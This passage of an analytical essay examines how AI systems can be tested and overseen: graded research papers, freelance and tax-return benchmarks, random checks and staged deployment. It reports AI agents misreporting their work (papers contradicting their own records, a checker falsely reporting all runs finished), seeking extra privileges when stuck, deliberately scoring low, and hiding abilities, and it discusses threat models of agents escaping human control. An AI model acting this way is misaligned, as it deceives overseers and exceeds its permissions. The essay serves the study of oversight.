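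The authors scored the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They had liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tried these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them too soon. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing hard to follow.

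A reviewing model rejected every draft over 15 rounds, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewing model's false-alarm rate is unknown because there was no good paper for it to accept. A program that rejected everything would have rejected the same drafts, so these rejections alone don't show that the model is a good grader.

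Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it still ran experiments too small to support its claims and made no new contribution, so the failure doesn't seem to be specific to one model or one piece of software.

Two research questions are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. In an essay on AI as Normal Technology, the core team acknowledges that it is known for its position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the full paper describes that position as sceptical. But the team recruited collaborators who disagreed with it, and it published the reviews. The scores were also so low that a modest bias would not change the verdict.

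The experiment is less encouraging as a model for routine testing, because each test needs an unpublished paper whose authors are willing to spend days grading, and the question loses much of its value once the paper is published. The instructions also told the agents that somebody would grade their work, so the results are evidence of ability but only weak evidence of how an agent would conduct research when it thought nobody was checking.

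Ordinary peer review would be cheaper but less reliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

#### Agreeing on the conditions in advance

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reduced part of the work of grading by having scientists set the criteria before any agent started. Ten scientists who work or have worked mainly at US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed the conditions each follow-up would have to meet to succeed. Nine agents, which were shown these conditions, wrote 135 papers, and GPT-6 Astra judged each paper against them four times. Writing a paper took about 14 hours on average, while judging it took less than half an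 hour. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same papers, notes that the judge gave a written reason for each verdict and pointed to evidence, so a person can check its work.

None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed at least one integrity condition. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers meeting all the integrity conditions. However, it was also the judge, and a model may miss the same errors when judging its own work that it missed when writing it.

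The lack of any successes makes the science look worse than it was. The judge found missing or inadequate files and records in 128 papers, for example when an agent had not saved a dated plan before running its experiments, but only 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Even so, a scientist would need to repeat much of the work before relying on a paper whose numbers contradict its own records.

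The two studies also differ on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues read its logs and found no attempt to misrepresent experiments in the final papers, while all 15 of its papers in the larger study failed the integrity check. The larger study used a different standard, which counted any mismatch between paper and code, whether or not it made the result look better. An overseer who reads only the headline of either study could misjudge how honest the system is.

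Conditions set in advance are more useful for rejecting papers than for approving them. A paper that invents its data is unacceptable whatever else it contains, but one that meets every condition may still be dull or miss a better explanation. Writing the conditions also takes expert time. A model drafted them from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

### Four markers and their exceptions

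An overseer who can't study every task in this detail could instead use the four properties from *Open Problems* as a guide: the task needs little information, its output can be checked, its steps can be checked, and the AI has no motive to do it badly. All four are worth looking for, but each has exceptions.

A task that needs little information is easy to stage but may be impossible to grade. For example, a company can describe a new drink in a paragraph and ask for a name, but nobody will know for years whether the name helped, or ever know how the rejected names would have sold. A task that needs a lot of information can also be easy to stage if the evaluator can copy that information, as with a code migration.

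Checkable output can be graded reliably only if the check is good. In METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' reviews, the pass rate rose considerably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but so did the number of passing patches that maintainers rejected because the main function didn't work. Choosing harder problems doesn't fix this. Yu and colleagues needed to strengthen the tests for a similar share of problems in their sample from SWE-bench Pro, although that benchmark is much harder for agents.

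Breaking a task into steps helps only if the list of steps is complete. In one of the research projects that Lee and colleagues studied, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built a completion checker from that schedule, so the checker reported that all 41 runs had finished even though four planned runs had never started. The combined result can also be wrong when each step is acceptable on its own. A translator may translate every clause of a contract acceptably but use two different words for the same legal term, so that a court reads them as two separate obligations.

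Motive depends on the system and the situation as well as the task, and the overseer can't observe it directly. Even without a motive, a system can make honest mistakes, and training can favour work that merely looks good to a grader. The content of a routine task can also give a system a motive. For example, a system summarising the minutes of a meeting might have a reason to slant the summary if the meeting was about replacing that system. The overseer would need to include such minutes in the tests, even if they are rare in real use.

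## Does economic value trade off against testability?

Chen and colleagues suggested that more valuable tasks may be harder to simulate and grade. Business strategy fits this pattern because it is valuable and nearly impossible to test. But software is also valuable, and people can test much of it. Birthday greetings don't fit the pattern either, since they are worth very little, yet no grader can prove that one is better than another.

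### What counts as value

Suppose an accountant who earns $50 an hour spends four hours on a tax return, and the firm charges the client $300. An AI system that prepares the return replaces $200 of wages and does work that sells for $300. If the firm has 10,000 such clients, the returns are worth $3 million in total.

These measures can rank tasks differently. A firm may charge $1 million for advice on a merger, far more than for a tax return, but earn more in total from tax returns. A fix to a free program may take one afternoon and have no price, yet benefit millions of people. Wages and prices also depend on who does the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects that on average cost $633 and took 28.9 hours. That is about $22 an hour, much less than many companies would pay an employee for the same work.

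An overseer also needs to know how much a bad result would cost. A wrong tax return might bring the client a $3,000 penalty, ten times the fee.

### The argument and its objections

The case for a trade-off goes roughly like this:

1. The most valuable work depends on particular and current information, such as one company's customers, staff and plans.
2. The worth of such work often becomes clear only after a long time, or only to experts.
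3. Tests of valuable work therefore cost more and reveal less than tests of cheap work.

The first premise applies much less when a firm tests an AI system on the firm's own past work, because its files already contain the information. Epoch AI did something similar with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. They say this kind of testing takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

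Past work can also be cheap to buy. Freelancers sold samples of their work to the Remote Labor Index for an average of $41 each. Most of these projects came with everything an outsider needed to do them, because freelancers are outsiders too and clients have to give them written requirements. Work inside a company is often less clearly documented. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which built tests from the needs of seven companies, found that requests left out important constraints and that the relevant facts were scattered across documents.

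Software is the best counterexample to the second premise. A company may pay a programmer very well for a bug fix that automated tests can check in minutes, even if the tests miss some faults. High pay often reflects how few people can do the work, but more people may be able to check it. The premise is more convincing for whole jobs than for single tasks, since companies also pay senior programmers to decide what to build.

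Even if none of the most valuable tasks could be tested, most of the total value could still come from tasks that are each worth little. A reply to a customer might be worth only $2, but five million replies would be worth $10 million, and each reply can be tested on its own.

The third premise leaves out the size of the budget, which can grow with the value of the work.

### Cost relative to value

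The earlier bound on bad results makes it possible to calculate when a test is worth its cost. Let c be the cost of one test, M the number of real uses, V the value of each use and L the loss from a bad result. With N tests and a grader that catches a share s of bad results, the expected loss is at most about 0.37ML/(sN), however often the system produces bad results. The tests themselves cost cN, so the overseer wants to minimise

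cN + 0.37ML/(sN).

The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at N = √(0.37ML/(sc)). If a bad result costs ten times as much as a good one is worth, so that L = 10V, the lowest possible total as a share of the value of all the uses is

2√(3.7c/(sMV)).

The cost of a test matters here only in relation to MV, the total value of the work. The following examples use invented prices.

| | Product description | Tax return | Month-long project, few uses | Month-long project, many uses |
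|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | $1 | $30 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of one use | $0.50 | $300 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Real uses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Share of bad results that the grader catches | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Best number of tests | about 140 | about 640 | about 22 | about 220 |
| Tests and expected losses, as a share of total value | 5.7% | 1.3% | about 110% | 11% |

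Testing a tax return costs 30 times as much as testing a product description, but the cost is a smaller share of the work's value. With 20 projects, the tests and possible losses together exceed the value of the work, so the overseer is better off not using the system. The same test becomes affordable with 2,000 projects.

If the cost of a test and the total value of the work both rise tenfold, testing still costs the same share of that value. Economic value therefore trades off against testability only if the cost of testing grows faster than the total value, or if the grader gets worse as the value rises.

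The strongest reason to expect a trade-off is that a test of highly specific work is useful to few customers. A developer can spread the cost of a coding test over millions of customers, but a test of whether an AI system can run one company's finance department is of little use to anyone else. The trade-off is therefore more plausible for the value of a single task than for total value.

The calculation also assumes that test episodes are indistinguishable from real use and that the grader raises no false alarms.

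### Grading expensive freelance work

The Remote Labor Index shows what grading paid freelance work requires. Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the professional's finished work. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. Their median price is $200, but some cost more than $10,000 or took over 100 hours.

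Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring lists, but work could satisfy every item on a list and still be unprofessional, especially in design. Each overall judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so three take about 34 minutes, or 2% of the time a professional spends on an average project.

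Running the AI can cost more than grading its work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes spending limits of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. If graders cost $60 an hour, one test of Fable 5 would cost at most about $184, which is less than the median price of a project. This excludes the cost of building the collection and training the graders.

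The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they grade reliably, because they rejected almost every project. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Majority votes are better evidence that the graders recognised the same good work. A majority of three such random graders would accept only about 0.26% of projects, while the actual graders accepted between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects from each of the six agents in the first round. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

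By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The new runs also used better agent software, so the gain since the first round is not due to the models alone. In this software, a second AI agent criticised the work until that agent approved it or the money ran out.

As grading became more expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human graders with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent so that the agent's acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The agent then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the agent accepted 18.8% and people 8.3%. Even if the agent accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people had accepted, people had rejected about two thirds of the projects it accepted.

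One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a convincing picture with an image generator and supplied a crude model that didn't match it. A grader has to open the model in the right program and inspect it to notice the mismatch, which AI agents still do badly. The critic may also have contributed, since work that one AI agent has approved may be more likely to fool another, but the comparison did not test this.

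Grading this kind of work therefore still requires people, but little of their time. The index is weaker on the first condition, realistic testing. Before each project, the agent receives instructions about the platform on which people will evaluate its work, so the scores are evidence of its ability but provide little evidence of how it behaves.

In the first round, the leading agent, Manus, completed six projects, which made up 2.5% of the total by number but only 1.2% by price. Their average price was well below the mean for all projects but above the median. In the later results, agents were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. Expensive or long projects are therefore not always harder for an AI to do, but neither result shows whether they are harder to test.

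### Tests built with companies

AlphaEval comes closer to work inside companies. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business, and cover six occupational areas. Lu and colleagues asked the companies what they needed, turned each need into a task with a grading procedure, and revised both with the companies.

The tasks run in closed environments and are graded automatically. Depending on the task, the graders compare the output with a reference answer, check it against a scoring list, operate a finished interface or use another model to judge the output. One area of work often needs several of these methods. For example, a report might contain figures that a program can compare with the source and a recommendation that it can't check this way.

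The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, a rival company's agent software. A firm that tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore badly misjudge its performance. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. A low score may mean the work is hard for AI, the grader is strict, or both.

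AlphaEval is evidence against a strict trade-off, since companies could turn at least some commercially important work into repeatable tests. But most companies seem to do this poorly. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, Lu and colleagues found that 17 had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. Seven had no explicit criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. This could be because the work is hard to test or because the companies have not invested enough in testing it.

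None of these studies appears to plot the value of tasks against their testability. Such a plot would need a price for each task, the cost of a convincing test, and the share of bad results that graders catch. Researchers can fairly easily look up the price as a wage or a fee, but they would have to measure the other two for each kind of work.

### Why benchmarks lean towards testable work

Even with those measurements, a plot based on existing benchmarks could be misleading, because benchmarks leave out tasks that nobody could grade. If the most valuable tasks were also the hardest to test, they would be missing from the plot.

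In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) gives advice based on Terminal Bench, a collection of difficult tasks for AI agents. He wants every task to be realistic work that somebody gets paid to do. But he also wants each task to have a program that almost always catches errors and accepts correct solutions, and instructions so complete that two experts would write equivalent checks. He rejects tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun, and tasks that rely on live services.

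These rules make scores fairer and easier to compare from year to year. But people get paid to make games more fun, and much office work depends on websites that change every day.

The Remote Labor Index avoids one of these restrictions by using human judgement, but it has others. It started with 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and removed 21 that failed its criteria, including physical labour and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final collection covers 23 categories and also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on talking to clients or working in a team.

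In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI reviews the index, GDPval and a third benchmark. Epoch AI expects AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, even very high scores would not show that AI can do a whole job.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose programs can grade tasks that account for 20% of the value of all work. If AI's success rate rises from 20% to 80% on these tasks and from 20% to 30% on the rest, a benchmark of gradeable tasks will show a gain of 60 percentage points, while the gain across all work, weighted by value, is only 20 points.

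The real proportions are unknown, but AI benchmarks seem to have the wrong mix of work. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues of 43 benchmarks (72,342 tasks), which found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming rather than on the occupations where most labour and economic value lie. Programming is easy to grade, but it is also what many AI researchers know best, so testability may not be the only cause.

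### When measurement changes the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies a related problem in the workplace, where an employee divides effort between tasks and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If working harder on one task makes working on another more burdensome, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, a teacher paid a bonus for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the unmeasured task is essential, and the employee would do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be best.

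A developer that competes on benchmark scores faces a similar choice, because engineering and computing time spent on gradeable tasks is not available for others. But if progress on one kind of task also helps with another, the same model predicts that rewarding the measured task can improve the unmeasured one.

There is some evidence of such broad progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks rather than suddenly on a few. This makes it less likely that developers have improved only what benchmarks measure, but the study doesn't cover work that needs more than text.

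### When checking costs more than the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simple version of the model, automating task i costs i/K, where i ranges from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and K represents computing power and accumulated knowledge. Verifying the result costs wt/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is right, and S is the expert's experience.

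Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it if wt/S is less than B, the most they are willing to pay for verification. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than people | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| People are cheaper than AI | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

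As K grows, AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task. The cost of verification doesn't depend on K, so cheaper computing doesn't lower it. More work then moves into the "runaway risk zone", where a firm has reason to use AI without verifying the results because it keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk.

The widening gap follows almost directly from the two formulas, so the model is not independent evidence that verification will fall behind. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can't simply take over the checking because it may share blind spots with the AI that did the work. The automated judge of freelance projects fits this concern, but machine-checked proofs are an exception. The model treats such exceptions as part of the automated work, along with any other check a program can do, so only the hard checks count as human verification.

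These formulas also use the same B for every task. Rearranging the condition shows that a firm can afford to verify a task if t is less than BS/w, so doubling the budget doubles the delay the firm can accept. If B rises with the value of the task, a firm can afford to verify a valuable task even when its results come late. In the model, value therefore trades off against testability only if the delay grows faster than the budget as tasks become more valuable, much as in the calculation with tax returns and projects.

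A trade-off could appear later, at least if value means price. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay for measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the work once required. If AI makes code corrections almost free, for example, the work that still commands a high price will increasingly be work that people can't easily check. Software would be just as useful as before, but it would no longer be such a good example of work that is both expensive and testable.

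### When nobody has a reason to check

An employee who can check an AI's work may still choose not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, accept an AI's result unchecked, or check the result and redo the task if they find an error. The worker is rational and knows how reliable the AI is. The employer cares more about success than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

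With the paper's default values, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and failure makes them lose 6 and 12. If the effort of doing the task by hand counts as a loss of 2.5 for the worker, and the employer bears 30% of that loss, the results depend on how good the worker is at finding errors.

| | Success rate | Benefit to worker | Benefit to employer |
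|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI with checking by a skilled checker | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is bad at finding errors will submit the AI's work without checking it, which saves the worker effort but leaves the employer worse off than before. When the worker is good at finding errors, both the worker and the employer benefit. Because each task goes either to the worker or to the AI, a small change in ability can abruptly change the worker's choice.

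A better AI can therefore make results worse. Suppose a faster worker spends only 1.25 in effort on the task and can't find any of the AI's errors. Working by hand is worth 3.25 to this worker and using the AI is worth 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 67%, using it becomes worth 3.38. The worker then switches to the AI, and the success rate on the task falls from 75% to 67%.

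Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on radiologists, using one clinician as an example. This clinician made fully correct diagnoses in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, but took about a third less time per case with AI. The difference in accuracy is only two cases, and they do not present the example as a test of their theory.

In the model, the ability to find errors depends only on the worker, but in practice it also depends on the task. Almost anyone can notice a wrong total on an invoice, while few people can notice a bad business strategy. If valuable work is harder to check, workers will have less reason to check it, even when the employer has much more to lose. The employer can change this by rewarding the checking itself, if it can observe how carefully workers check.

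## What the trade-off means for oversight that relies on tests

A tax firm that can test an AI system on only some kinds of return can let the system work unsupervised only on those kinds. Suppose 7,000 of the firm's 10,000 clients pay $150 each for simple returns, and the other 3,000 pay $650 each for complicated ones. If the firm can test the system only on simple returns, the system can work unsupervised for 70% of the clients, but they account for only 35% of the firm's $3 million in sales.

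The firm keeps the other 65% because its accountants can still prepare the complicated returns, but it loses the wages that the system would have saved. It can recover some of those savings by having the system draft complicated returns for an accountant to check, provided the accountant has a reason to check them. In exchange, the previously calculated limits on bad results apply to everything the system does alone.

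The firm also doesn't have to trust the system in general, because handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement with the system than handing over all of them. Herrmann and colleagues prove that anyone who would rationally let an agent make every possible decision must be in near-perfect agreement with it. If that person learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, they would have to share its preferences.

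In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8. If she always opens it, she gains $2 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but his payoff from opening it is equally likely to be $4 higher than hers or $3 lower. He opens it only if he expects to gain. If Alice lets Bob decide, she gains about $1.92 on average, so she should decide herself. The paper's score also counts missed gains against Bob, which makes the gap wider. If Bob shared her interests, she would gain $2.33. If he kept his bias but could see exactly what was in the box, she would gain at least $3.17. So a misalignment that is intolerable when the agent knows slightly more can become tolerable when it knows much more.

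### Splitting the work into checkable steps

The firm can also test more of the work on complicated returns by splitting it into small steps. One step might assign a single invoice to a category, and another might calculate how much value a machine lost over the year. At each step, the system gets the same limited information in tests as in real use. An evaluator then has to invent one invoice instead of a whole company, and a specialist can mark the answer in a minute.

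This makes extra work for the firm, which has to divide up each return and put it back together. Quality may also suffer, because a system that processes one invoice at a time can't detect that two of them are for the same van.

In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, proposed an extreme version of a closed task. A "boxed myopic" system talks to one person in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the reward it gets during that episode. Pressing the button to leave ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to influence the outside world, which would help even if the system recognised every test. Cohen accepts that this system could not interact with the economy at high speed, which would be inconvenient for some uses.

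Steps that are individually sound can still cause harm together. Suppose one step updates a supplier's bank details from an email, another matches an invoice to the supplier, and a third pays the invoice. If a fraudster wrote the email, all three steps can be carried out as instructed and the money will still go to the fraudster. To catch this, some step has to compare the email with what the company already knows about the supplier, which means giving the system more information.

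Short tests can also miss how a system behaves when a longer job goes wrong. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that realistic long tasks expose safety risks that rarely appear in simple settings. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got stuck, they tended to seek more privileges instead of asking the user for help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning about a similar problem in conversations, where a model may handle a user's first message well and the fifth badly because people extract harmful information gradually.

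The firm can test some finished returns as well as the steps. Each of these tests costs as much as before, but the firm may need fewer of them if the step tests have already ruled out most ordinary mistakes. It would still need many to rule out a rare fault that appears only in the finished return.

Some information is also impossible to withhold. To decide whether a company's costs qualify as research, a system has to know what the company was researching, and a description detailed enough for this may identify the company. An adviser on a merger needs to know both businesses, their competitors and the date. Splitting such work into steps still leaves at least one that needs most of the information.

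### How much to reveal to a system that may be misaligned

Limiting what a system knows can also limit the harm it can do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this for a designer who uses an AI system's advice to decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. The designer knows from past data that 25% of patients need treatment. The designer gives the system some attribute of the patients, and the system reports how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. A misaligned system can lie, but its report has to be consistent with that 25% rate.

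Suppose the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The system can claim that everyone in the small group needs treatment. It can't get the large group treated, because the designer would treat them only if at least half needed it, which is about twice as many as the past data allow. A misaligned system can therefore get at most 1% of patients wrongly treated, but this also means that an aligned system can help at most 1%.

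An attribute that separates 25% of patients from the rest raises both figures to 25%. In the best case, it identifies exactly the patients who need treatment. In the worst case, the designer treats 25% of patients, none of whom need treatment.

The possible gain and the possible loss grow at the same rate as reliance increases, so a designer who simply weighs one against the other never does better with partial reliance than with the better of full reliance and none. Partial reliance makes sense for a designer who must keep losses below a certain amount. For example, the tax firm might let the system decide research claims of up to $1,000 because the firm could refund all of them if they were wrong.

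This protection depends on what the designer already knows. If half of all patients need treatment, past data are consistent with treating either the 1% or the 99%, so a lying system can choose between them. At the tax firm, a system can mislead the accountants more easily about a kind of claim the authority accepts half the time than about one it nearly always rejects.

### Checking a sample of real results

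The firm can avoid simulation by re-checking a random sample of real returns. Suppose it selects a share r of the returns after the system has finished them, and the grader catches a share s of the bad ones in the sample. Each bad return then has a probability rs of being caught, so the system produces an average of 1/(rs) bad returns up to and including the first one caught.

With r = 10% and s = 90%, this is about 11. The number doesn't depend on how often the system produces bad returns, because a system that produces them less often takes longer to catch but does no more damage in the meantime. If each bad return brings a $3,000 penalty, the expected loss is about $33,000. Checking 1,000 of the 10,000 returns at $40 each costs another $40,000 a year.

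The calculation assumes that the firm gets each verdict immediately. If each verdict takes two years and 1% of returns are bad, the system will produce about 200 more bad returns while the firm waits. A weak grader also increases the damage. If the grader catches only 30% of bad month-long projects, the system will produce more than three bad ones on average by the time the firm catches one, even if the firm checks every project. At the previous section's figure of $1 million per bad project, the loss is about $3.3 million.

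Random checks are best for work where each bad result does limited damage and somebody can recognise it soon. They are little help if a single bad result, such as the publication of all clients' bank records, would ruin the firm.

### Widening use in stages

The firm could start with 300 clients and check all their returns. If one return in 100 were bad and the grader caught every bad one, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The test would use real files and real clients, but the firm would have to wait a season before using the system for the other 9,700. At $200 in wages per return, waiting would cost it $1.94 million in savings.

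OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company widens the use of its models in three stages: research in closed environments, practical work by its employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how well aligned a model is, it relies more on closed environments and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

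A clean record at one stage is weaker evidence about the next if the system can tell that the stakes have risen. A system that prepares tax returns for 300 bakeries doesn't yet have access to a multinational's accounts. If it would misuse that access, it has good reason to treat the bakeries honestly and wait. Herrmann and colleagues also note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because errors become harder to tolerate.

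The overseer can also use test results to decide how much a system may do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses this with a model in which a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. The overseer announces in advance which actions the system may take after each result.

If more capable systems tend to be better aligned, the overseer wants to give them more freedom, so capable systems gain by revealing what they can do. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the overseer can then do as well as someone who knew the system's ability and alignment from the start. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the overseer wants to restrict those that score well, so capable systems gain by scoring badly, much as Claude 3.7 considered doing in its biology exam. The overseer can then do no better than ignore the results and give every system the same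 permissions.

An overseer therefore needs some idea of how ability and alignment are related before deciding how much weight to give a score. The overseer can't learn this from scores alone if capable systems may score badly on purpose.

Stages can also be based on how much the agent does without approval, rather than on the number of clients. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. The tax firm could similarly require approval for every action at first, then for every tenth one, and later only for payments.

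### Evidence that does not come from tests

Other evidence can come from how a developer trained a model, what the model has done in real use and what happens inside it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
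- Strong tests and attempts to provoke misbehaviour suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted to do so while the developer's own staff were using it.
- Anyone monitoring the model would detect reasoning about subversion.

Only the claim about tendencies rests mainly on tests, but the others can fail too. Training records show what a developer rewarded, but the model may have learned something else. The claim about detection depends on the model's reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. A developer who wants to keep reasoning readable may also have to give up training methods that would make the model more capable.

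A mathematical proof of safety would be stronger than any of this evidence, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will do something unsafe in response to a given input. This holds even for agents that always finish and produce an answer, as language models do.

The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular agent, so an overseer could accept only systems simple enough to have one. The tax firm could use a conventional program for the arithmetic, and an engineer might prove that it always adds correctly. But nobody knows how to write such a program to judge whether a cost counts as research, so the firm would give up most of what makes an AI system useful.

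### Tests as one way to lower the cost of trust

Kovařík, who led the 2025 position paper on strategic behaviour, regards tests as one way to get good results from someone whose aims may differ from one's own. Other ways are contracts, penalties, repeated dealings and reputation. He values a test by how much it reduces the total cost of a good result. For example, a buyer who has a used car inspected can do without an expensive warranty.

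Suppose the tax firm would otherwise pay an accountant $40 to check each of 10,000 returns, or $400,000 in total. If tests make it reasonable to check only one return in ten, the firm pays $40,000. The tests are then worth up to $360,000 to the firm, even though they don't prove that the system is sound. They are worth this much only if the firm runs them and acts on the results. Kovařík and colleagues argue that game theory can help to scrutinise such reasoning by making its assumptions explicit.

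Kovařík also extends the comparison between AI systems and employees to people who seek power. Countries rely on courts, elections and term limits rather than testing presidential candidates for honesty. Companies increase an employee's authority gradually, and even security clearances mostly examine a person's history. A strategic person would behave well in an exam, so passing it would be weak evidence of how they would use power. If an AI system is equally strategic, passing tests should not be the main reason to give it power either.

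The best objection to this comparison is that people often do rely on evidence of honesty. A professor who has worked with a student for years may stop re-checking the student's data, and parents may hire a babysitter because the whole town considers her dependable. An AI system could build such a record much faster, since thousands of copies can work at once. But the record covers only one version, which the developer may replace within months. It also comes from situations in which the system had only as much power as people were then willing to give it.

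Honesty exams for politicians may also be rare for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Voters would probably learn something useful from a test of a candidate's basic numeracy, but parties would fight over who should write it. An AI developer can impose tests without anyone's consent. The comparison with politicians is therefore a better argument against relying on tests alone than against using tests at all.

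### Agents that may be too capable to test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter view of long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer plans that they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. If such an agent maximises reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, it has an incentive to remove them from the process.

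An evaluator could test whether a highly capable agent would escape human control by giving it a real chance to do so, but this would be dangerous because the agent might succeed. The evaluator could instead offer a fake chance, but an agent that recognises it as fake can behave well until deployment. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable planning agents. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that governments should relax these rules once researchers know how to make the agents safe.

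The strongest reply is that if an agent never gets proof that it is in real use, it can't be sure that any chance to escape is real. Tests can then expose or restrain it even if it recognises most of them, as the earlier calculations showed.

That reply is much weaker when one failure is enough for a catastrophe. With a perfect grader and perfectly realistic tests, the expected number of defections in 10,000 real uses is at most about 3,700 divided by the number of tests. Reducing that limit to 0.001 would take 3.7 million tests, each containing a convincing chance to escape human control. Some of these chances would be hard to simulate at all, such as one that arises only when the agent already runs much of a country's infrastructure.

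The proposed ban also depends on measurement, because regulators would have to decide which agents are sufficiently capable. Cohen suggests using proxies for capability and accepts that these would also catch some harmless systems. Tests of ability could help, but only if the agent doesn't hide what it can do.

### Can realistic tests and interpretability keep pace?

Other researchers hope to keep tests useful by improving them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that test environments should become as realistic as possible as models improve. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of real work and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any single method. These agents can find problems that fixed tests miss, but their results don't show how often those problems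 occur in real use.

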